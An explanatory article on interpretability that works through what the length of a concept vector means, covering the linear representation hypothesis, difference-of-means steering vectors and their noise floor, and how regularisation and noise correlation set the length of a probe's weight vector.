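# What the length of a concept vector means in a neural network

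## Concept vectors and the different things called magnitude

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept inside a neural network. Researchers have extracted such vectors from language models for concepts such as sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, gender and the Golden Gate Bridge. They use a concept vector to measure how strongly the concept is present in whatever the network is processing, or they add it to the network's internal state to push the output towards the concept, which is called steering. Like any vector, a concept vector has a direction and a length. Researchers readily interpret the direction, but they agree much less about the length. Some treat it as the strength of the concept, some use it to set the amount of steering, and many remove it by scaling the vector to length 1 before doing anything else.

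A network processes its input in layers, and its internal state at each layer is also a vector, called the activation (h). A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, computes one activation per token (a word or a piece of a word). It also keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A concept vector (v) has the same number of entries as h, often well over a thousand, so one can add v to h or measure h against v.

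Researchers compute most concept vectors in one of three ways. They can take the average activation on examples with the concept and subtract the average on examples without it. They can train a linear classifier, or probe, to detect the concept and use its weights as the vector. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and uses them to reconstruct activations, and pick the dictionary vector that seems to match the concept.

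### The vocabulary in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to define everything needed here. Suppose the activation for some token is h = (12, 5) and the concept vector is v = (0.3, 0.4).

The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so h·v = 12 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.4 = 5.6. The length of a vector, also called its norm or magnitude, is the square root of its inner product with itself, so ‖h‖ = √(144 + 25) = 13 and ‖v‖ = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Dividing v by its length gives its direction, v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one.

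The projection of h on the concept's direction, h·v̂ = 7.2 + 4 = 11.2, is how far the activation extends along that direction. The cosine of the angle between h and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, 5.6 / (13 × 0.5) = 0.86, so the angle is about 30 degrees. The projection equals the activation's length times this cosine.

If the concept vector is made ten times as long, v = (3, 4), its direction, the cosine and the projection stay the same, but the inner product h·v rises from 5.6 to 56. Scores computed as inner products with an unnormalized concept vector therefore depend partly on that vector's length.

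### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks store concepts as directions, though they don't have to. The idea is older than its current name. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that in the word vectors of a recurrent language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction leads from female words to male ones. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase's present popularity to a 2022 paper on toy models from the AI company Anthropic, which held that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. They count 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

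The hypothesis has a weak and a strong form, which differ in how many features networks represent as directions. Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) with separating the two. In the weak form, networks represent some features as directions, and in the strong form they represent all of them that way, or "all or the vast majority" in the softer wording of Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025).

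The strong form has several known counterexamples. In the best-known one, from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Lee and colleagues list others, including a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition and, in a recurrent network, concentric shells that encode a token's position by size. Braun calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models.

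The weak form has the opposite problem, because hardly anything could refute it. Whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues would prefer people to state the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a specific model, layer and dataset, and to say whether they claim that the information is merely readable there or that the network also uses it. Experiments on networks that learned the board game Othello from game records support this precision. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes trained to tell "my" discs from "yours" on the same kind of network reached 99 per cent. A claim about the length of a concept vector can hardly be more general than the claim that the vector exists, so it too applies only to one model, one layer and one way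 of defining the concept.

### Whether length is part of the hypothesis

Formulations of the hypothesis differ on length, though this often goes unmentioned. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, give two definitions that show the difference. Both concern pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as a picture of two dots and a picture of three. Under directional linearity, the difference between the two activations is αv, where v is the same for every pair and α can be any number. Under additive linearity, the difference is always v itself. If v = (0.3, 0.4), a pair whose activations differ by (0.6, 0.8) and another whose activations differ by (6, 8) satisfy the directional definition but violate the additive one. ‖v‖ is a fact about the concept only under the additive definition, because the directional one allows v to have any length.

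Sonthalia and colleagues then tested 46 vision models against the directional definition, using cosines, which discard length. For the step from two to three, they found a consistent direction within each type of image (dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres) in every model. The direction carried over between types in only 46.9 per cent of cases, so a concept's direction may hold for just one kind of input.

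Theoretical work on language models has moved between the same two positions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) started from the informal idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions, and worked with concepts that have a natural opposite, such as male and female. Many concepts, such as being an animal, have no opposite. To cover these, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the formalism from directions to vectors in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes their result as a vector "with fixed magnitude", so on that account the length is part of what represents the concept.

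A third group represents a concept's intensity as a number separate from its direction. The 2022 toy-models paper wrote an activation as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how active that feature is. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) also states the hypothesis as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), calls the property "intensity as scaling", meaning that a feature traces out a ray as its intensity rises. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), treats intensity as the magnitude of the activation along the concept's direction, which is the projection. Braun splits the activation into a part along the concept's direction and a part at right angles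 to it. For the example above, the split is (12, 5) = 11.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + (5.28, −3.96), so the strength of the concept in that token is 11.2.

The coefficient x measures strength only once the length of W is fixed, because three times W is the same vector as one and a half times 2W. Braun fixes that length at one, so the length of the concept vector carries no information in his scheme.

The claim that projection tracks intensity makes most sense for concepts that come in degrees, like size or sentiment. Even for these, Braun expects that beyond some point a larger projection adds little meaning. For categories such as languages or animals, he says only that magnitude might mean something different. The circle of weekdays illustrates the problem. Suppose that a model spaced the seven days evenly on a circle around zero. Neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees apart, so an activation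 for Wednesday, projected on the direction for Tuesday, would score 62 per cent of what a Tuesday activation of the same length scores. That score would not mean that the text was 62 per cent about Tuesday. Olah keeps intensity as scaling for such features by giving each point on the circle its own ray, so that distance from zero represents how intensely the day is present and the angle represents which day it is. The projection can then be read as intensity only if one knows the angle.

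Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A concept may be a displacement added to an activation, a readout that turns an activation into a number, or one term in a sum. Each of these claims can be stated without lengths or angles. Those enter with the evidence, when someone reports a cosine or steers by a certain amount, and a length means something only relative to a fixed scale. One of their cases is the search by Arditi and colleagues for the direction behind refusal. Arditi and colleagues computed a single difference of means and added it to activations at its full length. They also scaled it to length one and removed the activations' component along it. Both interventions worked and served as evidence for one refusal direction, but the vector's length affected only the addition.

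### Four magnitudes

Much of the confusion comes from the word "magnitude", which can refer to any of four quantities. They are distinct in the example if we also steer with a coefficient of α = 4, that is, add 4v to the activation.

| Quantity | Formula | In the example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | ‖h‖ | 13 | the input, the token, the layer |
| Projection of the activation on the concept's direction | h·v̂ | 11.2 | the activation's length and its angle to v |
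| Length of the concept vector | ‖v‖ | 0.5 | how somebody made v |
| Length added in steering | α‖v‖ | 2 | the coefficient and the length of v |

The concept is strongly present in this token, with a projection of 11.2 out of a possible 13, even though its vector v is only 0.5 long. A long concept vector can also have a small projection. For example, the vector u = (−2.8, 9.6) for another concept has length 10. Its direction is (−0.28, 0.96), so the projection of h on it is −3.36 + 4.8 = 1.44. Ranking the two concepts by vector length would put u ahead by a factor of twenty, although the concept behind v is nearly eight times as strong in this token.

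Steering mixes the quantities further. Adding 4v = (1.2, 1.6) changes the activation to (13.2, 6.6) and raises the projection from 11.2 to 13.2, an increase of 2, which is the length of the added vector. If we read the concept with the raw vector v instead of its direction, the score rises by α‖v‖², as Lee and colleagues derive, because the length of v scales both the addition and the reading. Here the score rises by 4 × 0.25 = 1, from 5.6 to 6.6. With the tenfold longer vector (3, 4) and the same coefficient, the projection would rise by 20 and the raw score by 100.

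Published coefficients are hard to compare for the same reason. Yao and colleagues point to two widely used steering methods that add differences of activations. Contrastive Activation Addition rescales its vectors to a common length across behaviours, but not across layers. Activation Addition keeps the lengths that result from the sampled activations, so a coefficient of 4 is a different intervention in each method.

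The length of the concept vector itself can be computed without knowing any angles. The 0.5 came from the entries of v alone, whereas the projection includes a cosine. Interpreting the 0.5 is harder, because angles can affect what it means in three ways. First, most concept vectors come from averaging or fitting over many examples, and an average of vectors is shorter the more their directions differ. Second, the ordinary Euclidean inner product is a choice, and a different one changes lengths and angles together. An example is the "causal" inner product, under which Park, Choe and Veitch made independently variable concepts perpendicular. Third, the network rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so the effect of adding a vector of a given length depends on how long the activation already was and on the angle between the two.

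## The length of a difference between two averages

Researchers often make a difference-of-means vector, s, by pairing each example of the concept with a counterexample that differs in little else. In Contrastive Activation Addition, the steering method that Braun studied, each pair is one multiple-choice question with two different answers. One question in the dataset for short-sightedness asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The network processes this question twice, once followed by the letter of the impatient answer and once by the letter of the patient one, and the researcher records the activation at the letter each time. Subtracting the patient activation from the impatient one gives the difference Δᵢ for pair i, and s is the average of the Δᵢ over all n pairs.

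The average of the differences Δᵢ equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one. How we pair the positive and negative examples therefore doesn't affect s, but it can greatly change the individual Δᵢ. Suppose the positive activations are (3, 4) and (3, −4), and the negative ones are (0, 4) and (0, −4). If we pair them in that order, both differences are (3, 0). If we swap the negatives, the differences become (3, 8) and (3, −8), which are nearly three times as long and point in very different directions. Their average is still (3, 0), so s has length 3 in both cases.

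### Size times agreement

To see where the 3 comes from, take the inner product of s with itself and write one copy of s as the average of the Δᵢ:

‖s‖² = s·s = (1/n) Σ Δᵢ·s

Dividing both sides by ‖s‖ turns each term into the projection of Δᵢ on the direction of s. A projection is a length times a cosine, so

‖s‖ = average of ‖Δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between Δᵢ and s. In the first pairing above, this is 3 × 1. In the second it is 8.54 × 0.35, which is also 3. So the length of s already contains angles. If s is short, the concept may barely change the activations, or it may change them a lot but in a different direction for each example.

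The average of cos θᵢ is the directional agreement. When all the differences have the same length, ‖s‖ is exactly that length times the agreement. Otherwise, the average length times the agreement approximates ‖s‖, and the approximation gets worse if the longer differences are also better aligned.

Agreement with s is slightly flattering, because every Δᵢ is part of the average that it gets compared with. The cosines between different Δᵢ avoid this. Suppose that all n differences have length L and that the cosine between two different ones is ρ on average. Then ‖s‖² is 1/n² times the sum of all the inner products Δᵢ·Δⱼ. In n of these a difference meets itself, which gives L². The other n(n − 1) have an average of L²ρ. Adding everything up gives

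‖s‖² = L²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

The table applies this formula to differences of length L = 10.

| Mean cosine between differences (ρ) | Length of s, 10 pairs | Length of s, 250 pairs | Length of s, unlimited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.04 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 0 |

With 250 pairs, a fall in the mean cosine ρ from 0.25 to 0.04 shortens s from 5.0 to 2.1, although each difference is as long as before. Even a mean cosine of 0.04 produces a vector more than three times as long as unrelated differences would produce.

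### The noise floor

The average of unrelated differences still has some length. When ρ = 0, the formula gives L/√n, which is 0.63 for 250 pairs and 3.2 for 10. This noise floor is the length s would have if the examples had nothing in common. One can calculate it from L and n or measure it by recomputing s with shuffled labels.

The same noise lengthens vectors for real concepts. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a correction for two sets of independent examples. If the activations have d entries, and each entry has variance σ² within a class, then noise adds dσ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) to the squared length of s on average, where n₊ and n₋ are the sizes of the two sets. Subtracting this amount from ‖s‖² gives a better estimate of the true squared distance between the class means. For paired data, the corresponding correction subtracts the average of ‖Δᵢ‖² divided by n, which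 brings the 2.1 in the table back to 2.0.

In a simulation with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class, Varshney set the true distance to 3.0σ for one concept and 0.5σ for another. The uncorrected lengths were 5.00σ and 4.03σ. The sixfold difference had almost disappeared because most of both lengths was noise. The correction gave 2.99σ and 0.44σ. It is less reliable for the weaker concept, because the estimated noise exceeded the squared length in 31 per cent of the runs and Varshney had to set the distance to zero.

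The correction for noise hardly matters when the contrast is strong. Varshney also compared harmful requests with harmless instructions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, again with 256 examples of each. At layer 16, the correction changed the distance from 61.43 to 61.33. A researcher can probably ignore the noise floor for a refusal vector, but it still matters for a subtle personality trait measured with 20 examples.

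A vector that gets shorter as the dataset grows is therefore no cause for concern. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, while steering with the resulting vectors improved. They attributed the shrinkage to regression to the mean, but a falling noise floor would produce the same effect.

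Adding examples to only one of the two sets reduces the noise in the length by a limited amount. Sets of very different sizes are common in work on image classifiers, where a concept might have 50 labelled pictures and the negative set is a random sample from millions. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They treat the labelled pictures as fixed, so their result covers only the noise from the random set. By Varshney's formula, 50 labelled pictures and an unlimited number of random ones leave as much noise in the length as 100 of each.

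### Agreement and length across 36 behaviours

Braun's experiments are the most detailed study of these quantities in a language model. He used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude of an AI assistant, and recorded activations at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. That model was released in 2023, several generations ago, so his numbers may not apply to current models. He expected the relationships to hold for other transformers but called for tests to confirm this.

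He first ranked the behaviours by how well their vectors steered the model, meaning how much they raised its preference for the answer that matches the behaviour. He also measured the share of prompts on which that preference fell, which ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the dataset. He then plotted the lengths of 500 differences per behaviour in three ways.

The raw lengths ‖Δᵢ‖ had a roughly symmetric distribution with a single peak for every behaviour. The more steerable behaviours tended to have differences that were somewhat longer and varied more in length. When Braun divided each length by the average for its own behaviour, the distributions looked alike for steerable and unsteerable behaviours. Inconsistent lengths are therefore unlikely to explain unreliable steering.

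Dividing by ‖s‖ instead separated the behaviours by steerability. This ratio averages at least 1, because an average vector cannot be longer than the average length of the vectors in it. It centred near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and averaged more than 4 for the least steerable ones. In the equal-length formula, a ratio of 2 corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.25 between differences, and a ratio of 4 to about 0.06. Even for the most steerable behaviours, the average vector is only about half as long as the differences that went into it, because most of each difference lies outside the shared direction and cancels in the average.

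Directional agreement, calculated from 250 pairs per behaviour, correlated with all of Braun's measures of success. Behaviours with high agreement had larger average effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way, and their vectors stabilised with less data. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, and steerable behaviours reached that level with fewer pairs. This is roughly the rate the equal-length formula predicts. A vector from 100 pairs should have a cosine with the true mean difference of 0.90 when ρ = 0.04 and 0.985 when ρ = 0.25.

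Braun's other predictor was the discriminability index, d′. To calculate it, one projects all the activations on a line, takes the distance between the two class means on that line, and divides by the spread of the classes along it (the square root of their average variance). On the line through the two means, that distance is ‖s‖ itself, so

d′ = ‖s‖ / (spread of the classes along s)

Two vectors of length 5 can therefore come from classes that overlap by very different amounts. If the spread is 1, d′ is 5 and the classes hardly overlap. If the spread is 10, d′ is 0.5 and most activations could belong to either class. Across the 36 behaviours, a higher d′ went with better steering on every measure. It also went with higher agreement, so the two predictors are not independent evidence.

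Noise can inflate d′ as well. If the activations varied equally in all 2,048 dimensions of Varshney's simulation and the two classes did not differ, the noise in s would still produce a d′ of about 4 on the examples used to calculate s. This inflation is smaller for real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others, and calculating d′ on fresh examples removes it. Braun calculated d′ on the same examples he used to calculate s.

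Braun added each s to the activations at its own length, so behaviours with long vectors also received a bigger push. Part of their larger average effect may come from that push rather than from a better direction, which limits what the correlations can show about length. The share of prompts that moved the wrong way is stronger evidence about direction, because pushing harder in a bad direction should not by itself turn failures into successes.

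Bas and Novak found no such relationship in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Across 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with how strongly the steered answers expressed the behaviour. This is not a clean replication, because they did not divide by the spread and their paper describes the separation as a difference between activations in one place and between trait scores in another. Still, their result does not support using raw length to predict steering success, and Braun's supports using d′ and agreement instead.

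Braun also made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Some contained an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some contained worked examples, and some ended before the answer letter. The cosines between vectors for one behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so a behaviour has no single difference-of-means vector and no single length. Prompts with instructions gave much higher agreement. When these prompts stopped before the answer, ten pairs were enough for a nearly stable vector in most datasets, but the vectors steered no better than the others. High agreement can evidently come from something other than a well-represented behaviour, such as similar instructions repeated across pairs. Their wording would shift the activations in the same way each time, and the average would keep that shift.

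### Everything else that differs between the two sets

A difference of means includes every concept that differs, on average, between the two sets. Suppose that two concepts differ and that they contribute the vectors v₁ and v₂. The length of their sum satisfies

‖v₁ + v₂‖² = ‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² + 2 v₁·v₂

If v₁ has length 3 and v₂ has length 4, s has length 7 when the two vectors point the same way, 5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The concept of interest contributes the same vector in all three cases, so we cannot infer its strength from ‖s‖ without knowing what else differs and the angle between the two vectors.

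In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generalise this to any number of concepts. They write the difference between two activations as a sum of concept vectors, which need not be perpendicular to one another, and split each vector into a part along the total and a part perpendicular to it. The parts along the total add up to its length, and the perpendicular parts add up to zero, since otherwise the total would point in a different direction.

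If v₁ = (3, 0) and v₂ = (0, 4), their total is (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The projections of v₁ and v₂ on that direction are 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5. Their sideways parts, (1.92, −1.44) and (−1.92, 1.44), cancel. This is the averaging identity applied to concepts instead of examples. If v₁ is the concept we wanted, it accounts for 1.8 of the 5 units, even though its own vector has length 3.

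Gao and colleagues also prove that when a layer has more concept directions than dimensions, different mixtures can produce exactly the same difference, so the mixture cannot be recovered from it. They use their decomposition to explain why a vector steers some inputs and fails on others, and they report supporting experiments with 100 concepts. The statement about length holds for any set of vectors with a given sum, so it does not depend on those experiments. However, it assumes that concepts add up linearly, and known counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis cast doubt on this for some concepts.

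### What balanced pairs and mean-centring remove

Researchers usually choose the two sets so that unwanted concepts cancel. In Braun's pairs the question is the same on both sides, so whatever it contributes equally to both activations drops out of Δᵢ. The answer letter does not cancel in this way, so if the short-sighted answer were always B, s would contain the difference between B and A as well as the difference between impatience and patience.

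Researchers therefore make A and B the matching answer equally often. Suppose that the behaviour contributes a vector of length 3 to each difference, and the letter contributes a perpendicular vector of length 4, with a plus sign when the matching answer is B and a minus sign when it is A. If the matching answer is always B, the average difference s has length 5. With a 60–40 split, a fifth of the letter's vector remains and s has length 3.1. With an even split, the letter's contributions cancel and s has length 3, the length of the behaviour's vector alone.

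Even with balancing, each individual difference Δᵢ still has length 5 and a cosine of only 0.6 with s. Agreement in such a dataset can therefore be low even when the network represents the behaviour consistently, if there is also a large, balanced nuisance. Braun interprets low agreement mainly as a sign that no single direction represents the behaviour well. To distinguish the two explanations, one could calculate agreement separately for the pairs whose matching answer is A and those whose matching answer is B. If the letter is causing the low agreement, agreement should be higher within each group.

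Without a negative set, the largest unwanted part is usually the average activation, because activations in transformers scatter around a centre far from zero. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (2023), the LessWrong writer ojorgensen averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, on 200 fantasy stories, did the same for science fiction and sports stories, and looked up the words in the model's vocabulary that each average most promoted. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtracting the centre, a step called mean-centring, the fantasy list began with "Elven" and "warrior" and the science fiction list with "cosmic" and "interstellar". The length of an uncentred average therefore comes mostly from the centre and would be about the same for any genre.

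The sports list was still vague after centring, with words such as "swirling" and "clenched". ojorgensen attributes this to a component for stories in general that remained in the centred vector. Subtracting the average of stories from many genres removed that component, and the list changed to words like "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". ojorgensen calls this evidence anecdotal, but it illustrates how the choice of what to subtract determines which concepts remain in the vector, and therefore its length.

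Subtracting the average activation for "Hate" from the average for "Love" removes the centre they share, but it also adds the negated hate vector to the result. If the love and hate vectors each have length 3 when measured from the centre, their difference has length 6 when they point in opposite directions and about 4.2 when they are perpendicular. Subtracting only the centre from the love average would leave a vector of length 3. A love-minus-hate vector can therefore be longer than a mean-centred vector for sports even if the model represents love no more strongly than sports.

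‖s‖ is the distance between the average activations of two sets of examples, in the units of the layer they come from. Reporting the number of examples, the average ‖Δᵢ‖ if the examples are paired, and the spread within each class makes that distance interpretable. Dividing the distance by the spread also allows comparison between layers. Varshney measured the distance between the means for harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen, in standard deviations of a single coordinate, and found 34 at layer 4, 61 at layer 16 and 56 at layer 24.

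## The length of a classifier probe's weight vector

Apart from noise, the data determine the length of a difference of means, but they don't determine the length of a probe's weight vector in the same way. A probe with weight vector w and bias b gives each activation h the score w·h + b, and a positive score counts as detecting the concept. Suppose that w = (0.3, 0.4) and b = −5. The activation h = (12, 5) then scores 5.6 − 5 = 0.6. If we multiply both w and b by ten, it scores 6. Every other score also grows tenfold, so the scores keep their signs and their order. The probe therefore makes the same decisions, with the same accuracy, whether w has length 0.5 or 5.

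This works only if the bias is scaled by the same factor as the weights. Scaling w to length 1 doubles it here, and if b stayed at −5, the score of the activation (6, 3) would change from −2 to 1. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) therefore divide b by the old length of w whenever they normalise a probe.

### Length as confidence

The length of w affects the loss in logistic regression, but not the accuracy. Logistic regression converts a score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the right answer. The probe gives (12, 5) a 65 per cent probability of containing the concept with the short vector and 99.8 per cent with the long one. The longer vector therefore cuts the loss from 0.44 to 0.002 if the concept is present, but raises it from 1.04 to 6.00 if the concept is absent.

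The score equals ‖w‖ times the signed distance from h to the boundary where the score is zero. The probability therefore rises from 50 per cent at the boundary to 73 per cent at a distance of 1/‖w‖, and reaches 95 per cent at about 3/‖w‖. Length works like inverse temperature in physics, so a larger value pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 without changing their order.

If every activation lies at distance 1 from the boundary and a share p of them lies on the correct side, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability at distance 1 is also p. This requires a weight vector of length ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 if 90 per cent of the activations are on the correct side and 4.6 if 99 per cent are.

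Freund, Grigas and Mazumder (2018), in *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression*, prove a bound for the general case. For each direction of w, they take the average distance by which examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary, counting correct examples as zero. The length of the best w is at most ln 2 divided by the smallest such average. With 90 per cent of examples on the correct side, the average is 0.1 and the bound is 6.9, so the actual length of 2.2 is well within it. The bound grows without limit as the overlap between the classes disappears.

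### Classes that a probe separates perfectly

If some w classifies every training example correctly, no length is best. Freund and colleagues show that multiplying such a w by larger and larger numbers brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it. The length then depends on when training stops. In the simple case with every activation at distance 1, gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches a length of about 7 after a thousand steps and about 14 after a million. A longer vector from such a probe may only mean that the probe trained for longer.

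The direction of w can settle while its length keeps growing. As w grows, the loss on each correctly classified example shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so the closest examples account for most of the loss. When ‖w‖ is 1, an example at distance 1 contributes about 2.5 times as much loss as an example at distance 2. When ‖w‖ is 10, it contributes 22,000 times as much. Further training then mostly moves the boundary away from the closest examples, and w turns towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, called the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to this direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues write that Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, arrives at clearly different solutions, so the direction can also depend on the training method.

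Perfect separation is common because activations have so many dimensions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on a late layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, for 148 kinds of object such as cars, dogs and buildings. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, and put no penalty on the weights. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable. The researchers concluded that the length of w was hard to interpret, and used only its direction.

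We learn little about the concept from this kind of separability. In 99 or more dimensions, a flat boundary can split 100 points into any two groups unless the points are specially arranged, so they would have been separable with random labels too. On new images, the probes averaged only 81 per cent accuracy.

### What a penalty does to the length

The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. Doubling w quadruples this penalty, so beyond some length the penalty grows by more than the logistic loss falls, and the best length is finite. The table gives the best length for the simple case where every activation lies at distance 1 from the boundary.

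| Penalty λ | 90% on the correct side | 99% on the correct side | 100% on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | no limit |

A small ridge penalty barely changes the length of w when the classes overlap a lot, but when they are separable, the length is finite only because of the penalty. At λ = 0.1, the length also can't be used to tell a probe that is right 99 per cent of the time from one that is always right. A ridge penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the length of a penalised w partly reflects that assumption.

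In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for language models, where labelled activations are often nearly separable. Their method first rescales the activations so that every coordinate has the same spread. It then tries several values of λ and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on examples held back from training. Finally, it converts the weights back to the original coordinates and scales the result to length 1. Since accuracy does not depend on length, λ is chosen only for its effect on the direction and the bias. There is no particular reason to expect the length it produces to give accurate probabilities.

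The choice of λ also affects the direction. In their tests of RAPTOR, Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the examples each time, and measured the cosines between the resulting vectors. Averaged over layers, the median cosine was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one.

The length of the weight vector w matters again in steering. A step of size α along the probe's direction changes the score by α‖w‖, so the step needed to raise the probe's probability to a target is the score for that target minus the current score, divided by ‖w‖. For an activation on the boundary, where the current score is zero, the step is inversely proportional to ‖w‖. In the last column of the table, a probe trained with λ = 0.1 would move such an activation more than three times as far as one trained with λ = 0.001, with the same data, direction and target probability.

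### The Gaussian case

With unlimited data and overlapping classes, one can calculate the length exactly. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and follow Gaussian distributions with means μ₊ and μ₋. Suppose also that they share a covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the density of a class at h is −½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ). Subtracting the negative class from the positive one gives the logarithm of the odds that h contains the concept:

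log-odds = (Σ⁻¹δ)·h + constant, where δ = μ₊ − μ₋

The terms with h squared cancel because both classes have the same Σ. The score of a logistic probe is an estimate of the log-odds, also called the logit, so with enough data training arrives at

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds this direction. The length follows from the log-odds. Here δ is the true difference of means, which the vector s from the previous section estimates. The entries of δ are in units of activation and those of w are in logits per unit of activation, so changing the unit of activation makes one vector longer and the other shorter.

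Suppose that δ = (2, 0) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, so w = (2, 0) as well. If we stretch all activations tenfold, δ becomes (20, 0), the variances become 100, and w becomes (0.2, 0). The difference of means is ten times as long and the weight vector a tenth as long, but the classes overlap exactly as much as before, and w·δ is still 4. A probe from a layer with larger activations can thus have a shorter w for a concept that is just as easy to detect. A ridge penalty with the same λ is also effectively weaker where activations are larger, because the penalty on a w a tenth as long is a hundredth as large.

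Stretching only some coordinates also turns w. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) proves that multiplying one coordinate of the activations by some factor divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic probe by the same factor. In the paper's two-dimensional experiment, stretching the coordinate that contained the concept a thousandfold moved the probe's direction away from the concept. Suppose noise had given a probe w = (2, 0.1) instead of (2, 0), an error of 3 degrees. After the stretch, w would be (0.002, 0.1), which is 89 degrees away from the concept's direction. Rescaling each coordinate before training, as RAPTOR does, guards against this.

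Correlated noise changes the length even if the units stay the same. Let δ = (1, 0) and let both variances be 1. Without correlation, w = (1, 0), which has length 1. If the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.9, then

w = Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −0.9) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ (5.3, −4.7)

This vector has length 7.1 and points 42 degrees away from δ, although the concept still shifts the activations by (1, 0). The concept doesn't affect the second coordinate, but most of the noise in the first coordinate also appears there, so subtracting the second coordinate from the first makes the concept easier to detect. The best probe's accuracy rises from 69 to 87 per cent. The length of w reflects this improvement, which comes entirely from the correlation in the noise.

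Two concepts in the same layer can have probe vectors of different lengths for this reason alone. In the same correlated noise, a concept that shifts activations by (1, 1) has a probe vector of length 0.74, and one that shifts them by (1, −1) has a probe vector of length 14. Both shifts have length 1.4. Ranking the concepts by ‖w‖ would put the second ahead by a factor of 19, only because the noise varies less in the direction of its shift.

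### Filters and patterns

The vector (5.3, −4.7) detects the concept well, but it is misleading as a description of how the concept changes activations, because the concept never lowers the second coordinate. Pahde and colleagues borrow two terms from researchers who had met this problem when analysing brain recordings. A filter is a vector that detects a concept, such as the weights of a probe. A pattern is a vector that describes how activations change when the concept is present. With two classes, the pattern that best fits the activations by least squares is the difference between the class means.

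In the Gaussian case, Σw = δ, so multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix gives the pattern. For example, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, multiplying the matrix by (5.3, −4.7) gives approximately (1, 0). Someone with only a probe and a set of activations could use this to estimate the concept's shift. But if the length of w is arbitrary, only the direction of the estimate is meaningful.

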